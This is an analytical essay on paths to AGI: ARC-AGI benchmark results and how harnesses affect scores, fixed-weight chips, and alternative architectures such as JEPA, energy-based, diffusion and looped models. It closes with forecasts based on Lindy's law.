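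Low-rank adapters reduce this cost, because thousands of users can share the main weights while each has a small adapter. It is less clear whether an adapter can hold months of experience. Weights can now change in use, but nobody has publicly shown a system that changes them for months, keeps its earlier abilities and remains affordable. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning may be closer than people assume, whereas Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025 that reaching a human level of it could take another five to ten years.

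### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best evidence on how much a model can learn without changing its weights. He designed them to measure how well a system learns tasks it hasn't seen, and solving them takes little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured grids like the first version but combines more rules. A puzzle might include a key that shows a different colour for shapes with one, two or three holes, and the solver has to colour other shapes by counting their holes.

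ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. After working out how to move through the maze, the player still has to learn how the guards fight and where the patrols will go next.

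| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best models | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI's own table | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

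Software around the model was already important in late 2025. The company Poetiq built a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers, and ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that it scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2. The system cost about $30 a puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5 alone.

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model with different *harnesses*, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

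The standard harness is therefore rather like Patel's saxophone lesson, because the model repeatedly has to start again from notes. Astra wrote very good notes, using a compact code it made up to record objects, controls and plans, but it still solved much less than when it could keep its reasoning. Keeping its reasoning also let it use 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved under both harnesses. This supports Patel's claim that notes lose useful experience. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that learning a new skill requires new weights, because Astra's weights stayed the same throughout.

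Part of Astra's score comes from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is eight times as high, so the model itself must have improved a lot too.

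Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% officially. If correct, this would mean that more of the performance comes from the harness. But the figure is the vendor's own, and developers can tune a harness to games they have already seen, so it needs independent confirmation on hidden games.

OpenAI argues that any test measures a model together with its software. This is reasonable both for judging what a product can do and for the question of fixed weights, since people couldn't learn a game either if they forgot their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and now reports both scores. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the gain because the fair comparison is with another model that has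 good context management.

Training also contributed to Astra's performance. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because even a machine that solved a game might need far more exploration. But the number of actions measures only experience within the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for prior knowledge, and Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read, perhaps including many similar puzzles. Human players also bring years of experience, and nobody has a good way to compare that with Astra's training.

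ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The test also scores each game separately, so it doesn't show whether playing a hundred games would make Astra better at the next one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* correctly reports that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but this leaves Patel's objection about months of work largely untested.

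### Weights wired into a chip

Some chips now fix a model's weights in hardware. The start-up Taalas wired an eight-billion-weight Llama model into the circuits of its HC1 chip, which makes the model run extremely fast. An owner can't retrain those weights, and a new model requires manufacturing a new chip.

Such a chip can still learn from examples in its context, read notes from earlier sessions and use low-rank adapters. For an input x, an adapted layer computes

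Wx + B(Ax)

The circuits compute Wx, while ordinary memory holds the much smaller A and B. Each user could have a separate adapter. The permanent weights would be safe from catastrophic forgetting, but an adapter that keeps learning could still lose what it had learned earlier or make the whole model behave worse. A chip designed only to run the model would presumably need another machine to train the adapters.

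The more serious limit is that the ability to learn from context also depends on the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could both take notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Astra made much better use of them. An older model wired into a chip can get better notes, a better harness and a new adapter, but not the next model's ability to learn from them. This matters a great deal for a general-purpose system as long as new models learn much better than the ones they replace, though it matters little for a fixed task such as sorting support requests.

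## What other architectures have shown

Some people, including Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis, expect general intelligence to take both scale and at least one new idea. Their view falls between those of people who expect scale to be enough and people who call language models a dead end. Critics often attribute this middle view to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, too, but his remark on the subject was weaker than they suggest.

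### Scale and one more idea

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was back in an age of research. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, mainly because models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought a second student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well would probably have the better career.

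Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared people to learn sight and movement quickly, since our ancestors needed both for millions of years. But those ancestors had no use for algebra or programming, and people still learn both from far fewer examples than a model needs. He infers that people have a better general method of learning than models do, which a machine could presumably use too. This is a good reason to think that such a method exists, but not that anyone will find it soon. Sutskever said he had ideas about it that he couldn't discuss, and expected a system that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years.

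He also said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but something important will still be missing. This makes his view harder to test, since higher scores alone can't refute it. He also has a stake in the answer, because his company, SSI, had raised $3 billion to develop a different approach.

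Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes Altman as betting that there is another architecture to find, as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, an older recurrent design. Altman said this at Stanford on 14 February 2026, apparently when asked which research areas were undervalued. In the same talk, he told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI (*Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks*, The Stanford Daily, 2026), which would be around 2028. He predicted a better architecture but didn't say that AGI depends on it.

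In December 2025 Demis Hassabis guessed that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer or AlphaGo, in addition to scaling (Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025)). The next month he named the likely areas as continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context and long-term planning, and rejected LeCun's view that large models are a dead end (Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026)). He is sure they will be a key component of AGI but unsure whether they will be the whole of it.

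The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that Hassabis said on a later podcast that scaling still worked, though the returns were "a bit less" than at the start. By May 2026 he had more confidence in the industry's technical path and expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). His standard for AGI is unusually high, because he wants a system that could come up with something like general relativity. This may partly explain why he expects to need breakthroughs and Altman doesn't.

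### Predicting representations

LeCun's JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) changes what the model predicts. During training, software hides part of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into lists of numbers, and a second network predicts the lists for the hidden part. The loss is the difference between the predicted lists and those a copy of the encoder produces from the whole video. Because the loss never compares pixels, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet.

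The encoder could also leave out everything, giving every video the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. V-JEPA, the video version, avoids this by slowly updating its copy of the encoder as a running average of the original's weights, instead of training the copy directly.

The best-known result is from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, 2025). They trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of video. They used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a smaller network to predict how a robot arm's movements would change the encoder's output. A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The software uses the smaller network to simulate many possible movements, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and searches again near them. The robot makes the first movement in the resulting plan,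 and the software plans again.

In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Planning took 16 seconds per action. A rival model that predicted video took four minutes per action and never completed the same task. There were few attempts, but the result directly supports LeCun's claim that predicting every detail is wasteful.

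However, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the cup in the gripper. The system worked out how to get from one picture to the next, while people did the higher-level planning that LeCun admits nobody knows how to teach. They also had to look for a camera position that worked well. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so its success is evidence for changing the training target rather than the network.

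LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The publication Transformer describes the company's aim as a general model of actions and their consequences, which might eventually cover abstract goals such as entering a new market. So far, systems of this kind handle only fairly short, specific tasks. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, a co-founder, said the company was still researching and building, and he gave no product plans or dates, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which cites TechCrunch. The funding is evidence of investors' confidence in LeCun, but there is no product yet by which to judge the method.

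Other developers combine abstract prediction with generated video. PAN 2, which a university institute in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts how an internal representation will change and then reconstructs video from that prediction. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that this lets people check the prediction against what really happens, which is difficult with abstract numbers alone. The institute reports strong results on physical consistency and cause and effect, and it has released the weights and code, so others can test these claims.

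### Scoring a whole answer

*Energy-based models*, which LeCun also favours, change how a system judges an answer. Instead of giving each token a probability, they give the whole answer x a single number, its energy E(x), and a lower energy means a better answer. To turn energies into probabilities, they would need

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible answer. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares the cost of this sum with what an autoregressive model pays. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of ten. The autoregressive model calculates 50,000 scores for each token, or 500,000 in total. The sum Z has 50,000¹⁰ terms, about 10⁴⁷, which no computer could add up.

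Comparing two answers doesn't require Z, because it cancels out:

p(x) / p(y) = e^(E(y) − E(x))

An energy-based model can easily compare two given answers, but it still has to find a good one among 10⁴⁷. The search can miss the best answer. It can also find a wrong answer to which the model mistakenly assigns a low energy, and a more thorough search makes this more likely. Scoring whole answers avoids committing to each token, but the difficulty then lies in the search and the scoring.

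A language model can propose the candidates, which makes the system much like a language model with a verifier. Miranda calls the Lean proof checker a hand-built energy function because it in effect gives a valid proof zero energy and an invalid one infinite energy. Systems that write many proofs and keep the one that passes already get some of the benefit of an energy function. It is not yet known whether a learned energy function can provide that benefit where no exact checker exists.

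In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues trained models with up to 800 million weights. In their experiments, the energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than ordinary transformers as training grew, and gained more from extra computation per prediction. But on text the models scored only the next token at each step, so the experiments didn't test LeCun's idea of judging a whole answer. Each training step also took several times as much computation as it did for ordinary transformers.

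Niimi (2026), in *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, connected an energy-based model with 31,000 weights to GPT-2 to generate smartphone reviews. The energy-based model learned which combinations of brand, price and rating go together, and gave less likely combinations higher energy. Relabelling a mid-priced Apple phone as an entry-level one raised the energy by 7%, while doing the same to a minor brand lowered it by 1%. With this model attached, GPT-2's loss on real reviews fell from 3.59 to 3.32. When a simple network passed on the same information, the loss was 3.52. Niimi chose an old language model because a recent one might already have learned these patterns, which would make the energy-based model's contribution harder to measure. For the same reason, the result can't show that a recent model would benefit.

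Miranda wants to convert existing language models into energy-based ones, because starting from scratch would discard the training that companies have already spent billions on. His group was only starting this work in June 2026.

### Writing or predicting several tokens at once

A *diffusion language model* can fill in the tokens of a text in any order, rather than only left to right. In the common version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts all the hidden tokens from the rest. To write, it starts with a row of blanks, fills in the tokens it is most confident about, and runs again on the result. The simplest designs never change a token once it is filled in, but others can blank it out again, which lets the model revise an early choice after it has written later parts of the text.

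Filling several blanks at once can produce nonsense. Suppose an answer has two blanks and should be "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The model correctly gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If it fills both independently, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one blank and running the model again for the other solves the problem but takes another pass. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng et al., 2025) proves that a few passes can be enough for fluent text, but that in some cases the number of passes has to grow with length if the whole sequence must be correct. A chain of reasoning is presumably closer to those cases.

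*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 66% on MMLU, a broad exam, which was about the same as the Llama 3 model of its size and close to Chinchilla's 67.5%. It was also roughly as good at supplying the previous line of a Chinese poem as the next one, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o got 83% of the next lines right but only 34% of the previous ones. LLaDA did worse than GPT-4o on next lines and better on previous ones, so the order in which a model writes affects which tasks it does well.

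Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, announced in May 2025, wrote 1,479 tokens a second. By Google's own figures, it roughly matched the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at programming, but scored 40% on a set of hard science questions where Flash-Lite scored 57%. Later that year Ant Group released LLaDA2.0, a diffusion model with 100 billion weights, which it made by converting an autoregressive model, much as Miranda proposes for energy-based models. These results show that models can write fluent, useful text without producing it one token at a time, but they give little reason yet to think that diffusion models reason better.

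*Multi-token prediction* makes a smaller change, since the model can still write one token at a time. It helps with some of the planning tasks on which next-token training fails, and it also works at much larger scale. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, found that a model with 13 billion weights solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a similar model trained to predict only the next token. Their smallest models did worse with this training, so tests on those alone would have missed the benefit.

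The Chinese company DeepSeek then used multi-token prediction in DeepSeek-V3 (2024), a model with 671 billion weights, and had it predict one extra token. In a trial with a model about a third of that size, this raised the score on a programming test from 44.5% to 53.7%, while the MMLU score fell slightly, from 67.5% to 66.6%. The extra token was right 85% to 90% of the time, so the finished model could use it as a draft and write almost twice as fast. Multi-token prediction has had a fairer test than most of the alternatives, and it has been a useful improvement to language models rather than a replacement for them.

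### Reasoning without writing

Each step in a chain of thought passes information to the next through tokens, which carry very little. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 holds at most 16 bits, while a typical internal state for one position, a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers, has room for 65,536 bits. *Looped* networks feed such lists back into the same blocks several times before producing a token, so they can take more steps in sequence without reducing each result to a token.

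In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason by feeding its internal state back in as input instead of writing out its steps. On logic puzzles that require searching through a network of facts, the model scored 97% with this method, compared with 77.5% with written steps. On school mathematics it scored 34%, compared with 43%. One explanation for the puzzle result is that an internal state can keep several possible paths open, while a written step has to name one.

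*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro models, which are looped models that had much more training. The larger one, with 2.6 billion weights, was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights on many tests. It runs its blocks four times, so each token takes about as much arithmetic as in a model with 10.4 billion weights. Looping therefore saved a lot of memory but not much computation. In controlled experiments, looping helped models combine the facts they had but didn't help them store more.

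The disadvantage is that nobody can read the reasoning. People can check a written chain of thought, at least roughly. Developers can also train a model on good examples of written reasoning, but they have no comparable collection of examples for internal states.

Two very small networks take the idea further and write no text at all. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM), from the start-up Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights. One part updates quickly to work out details and another slowly to guide it, and the network repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle. The *Tiny Recursive Model* (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, has only 7 million weights and replaces both parts with a single two-layer network. It keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to improve the answer, and repeats. Both models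 attracted attention in 2025 for their scores on Chollet's grid puzzles:

| Model and test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, developers' figures on public puzzles | 40.3% | 5% |
| HRM, ARC Prize's figures on hidden puzzles | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, developer's figures on public puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM, ARC Prize's figures on hidden puzzles | 40% | 6.2% |

Several large language models scored no better at the time, so these puzzles don't require hundreds of billions of weights. But ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) found that HRM's success had little to do with its hierarchy. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM's score when it replaced HRM's two parts. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered far more, and going from no revision to one added 13 points.

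ARC Prize also found that HRM transferred little from one puzzle to another. Its developers train it on the solved examples that come with each test puzzle, and give every puzzle an identifying code that must appear in the training data. When ARC Prize trained it on only the test puzzles' examples, without the hundreds of other puzzles, its public score dropped only from 41% to 31%. HRM is therefore closer to test-time training than to a general solver that can work out a new puzzle without training on it first. TRM uses the same setup.

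Language models have since scored far higher than both networks, reaching about 95% on ARC-AGI-2 by September 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair to a network that is thousands of times smaller and was trained on no text. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, what it achieves with so little is interesting. Still, neither network can answer a question in words, and nobody has shown that the method works on problems without a fixed grid and a single right answer.

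### Chips that favour transformers

Most of these alternatives have had far less training than the language models they would replace. LLaDA, for example, was trained with about a third as much computation as GPT-3, from 2020, by a rough estimate that multiplies weights by training tokens. The alternatives' lack of general abilities is therefore weak evidence against them. Good results on puzzles are also only weak evidence in their favor, because many methods work on a small problem and then stop improving. A fairer test would be to train each design at several sizes, with the same data and computation as a transformer, and compare how fast the results improve.

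Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives one reason why few people run such tests. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the best idea. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential training method by the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran it poorly. In 2012 a team needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips, a type of chip originally designed for video games.

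Transformers suit today's chips because training can process all the tokens of a text in parallel. A network that has to finish one loop before starting the next leaves more of the chip idle. Manufacturers then design new chips and software around transformers, which makes other designs more expensive to try. Another design may therefore perform worse per dollar only because the hardware doesn't suit it.

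The hardware lottery doesn't favour transformers everywhere, though. When a graphics chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and a diffusion model can work on many tokens each time it reads them. If a 70-billion-weight diffusion model finalised eight tokens per pass, the H100's limit would rise from 48 tokens a second to as much as 384. The advantage shrinks when the chip serves many users at once, because its arithmetic units are already busy. A looped model also suits newer chips with fast but small on-chip memory, because it reuses the same few weights.

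The hardware lottery also doesn't explain why JEPA or the tiny recursive networks haven't produced general abilities, because both run well on the same chips as language models. They lack the years of work and the money that companies have put into training, data and tuning for language models, and more suitable chips wouldn't provide those.

Sutskever doubts that it takes enormous computation to show that a new idea works. He told Patel that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips, equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So a small laboratory can discover the next transformer, but confirming that it works at scale would probably take a large one.

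### How long a new paradigm might take

Critics who say that language models can't become AGI often conclude that AGI must be far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argued that this doesn't follow. He considered how big a change AGI would need. LeCun accepts deep learning and rejects only language models, so on his view the next step is about as big as the transformer, which was then nine years old.

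Alexander estimates the wait with *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another one within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

This gives an even chance when t equals T and a 25% chance when t is a third of T:

| Last advance of that size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
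|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander uses the 25% figures to argue that even someone who thinks AGI needs another transformer or another deep learning revolution should give it a one-in-four chance of arriving in the next three to five years, about when many believers in language models expect it. But the same formula gives an even chance that the next transformer takes more than nine years, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 81 years. The law therefore supports the claim that AGI might be very far away as much as it supports Alexander's claim that it might be close.

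The law also assumes that we are looking at a random moment between two advances. In 2009, 42 years after Alexander's date for the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 50% chance that the next big step would not come before 2051, but deep learning arrived a year later. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an eight in nine chance of another such advance by 2026. By Alexander's account, none came. Two examples don't refute a rule about probabilities, but they show that a single waiting time contains little information.

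He expects the next advance to come sooner than the law predicts, because there are many more researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. He accepts that good ideas may get harder to find, but says growth in the number of researchers has usually made up for this in other fields. That is plausible, but an advance as big as the transformer may not be the one AGI requires, and AGI may require more than one. If it requires two independent advances, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of both arriving by then is about 6%.

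Even after a breakthrough, developers would need time to use it. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that most of that time went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computers ready. This argument is strong for a method like multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek used to train a very large model within months of the Gloeckle paper. It is weaker for a design that needs different chips or a kind of training data nobody has collected.

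His last argument is that companies have no reason to take risks on a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing proposals and then continue from where language models left off. Such proposals exist, but few have been tested anywhere near the size at which scaling would stop, so a few months might be enough to start the experiments but not to find a proposal that works.
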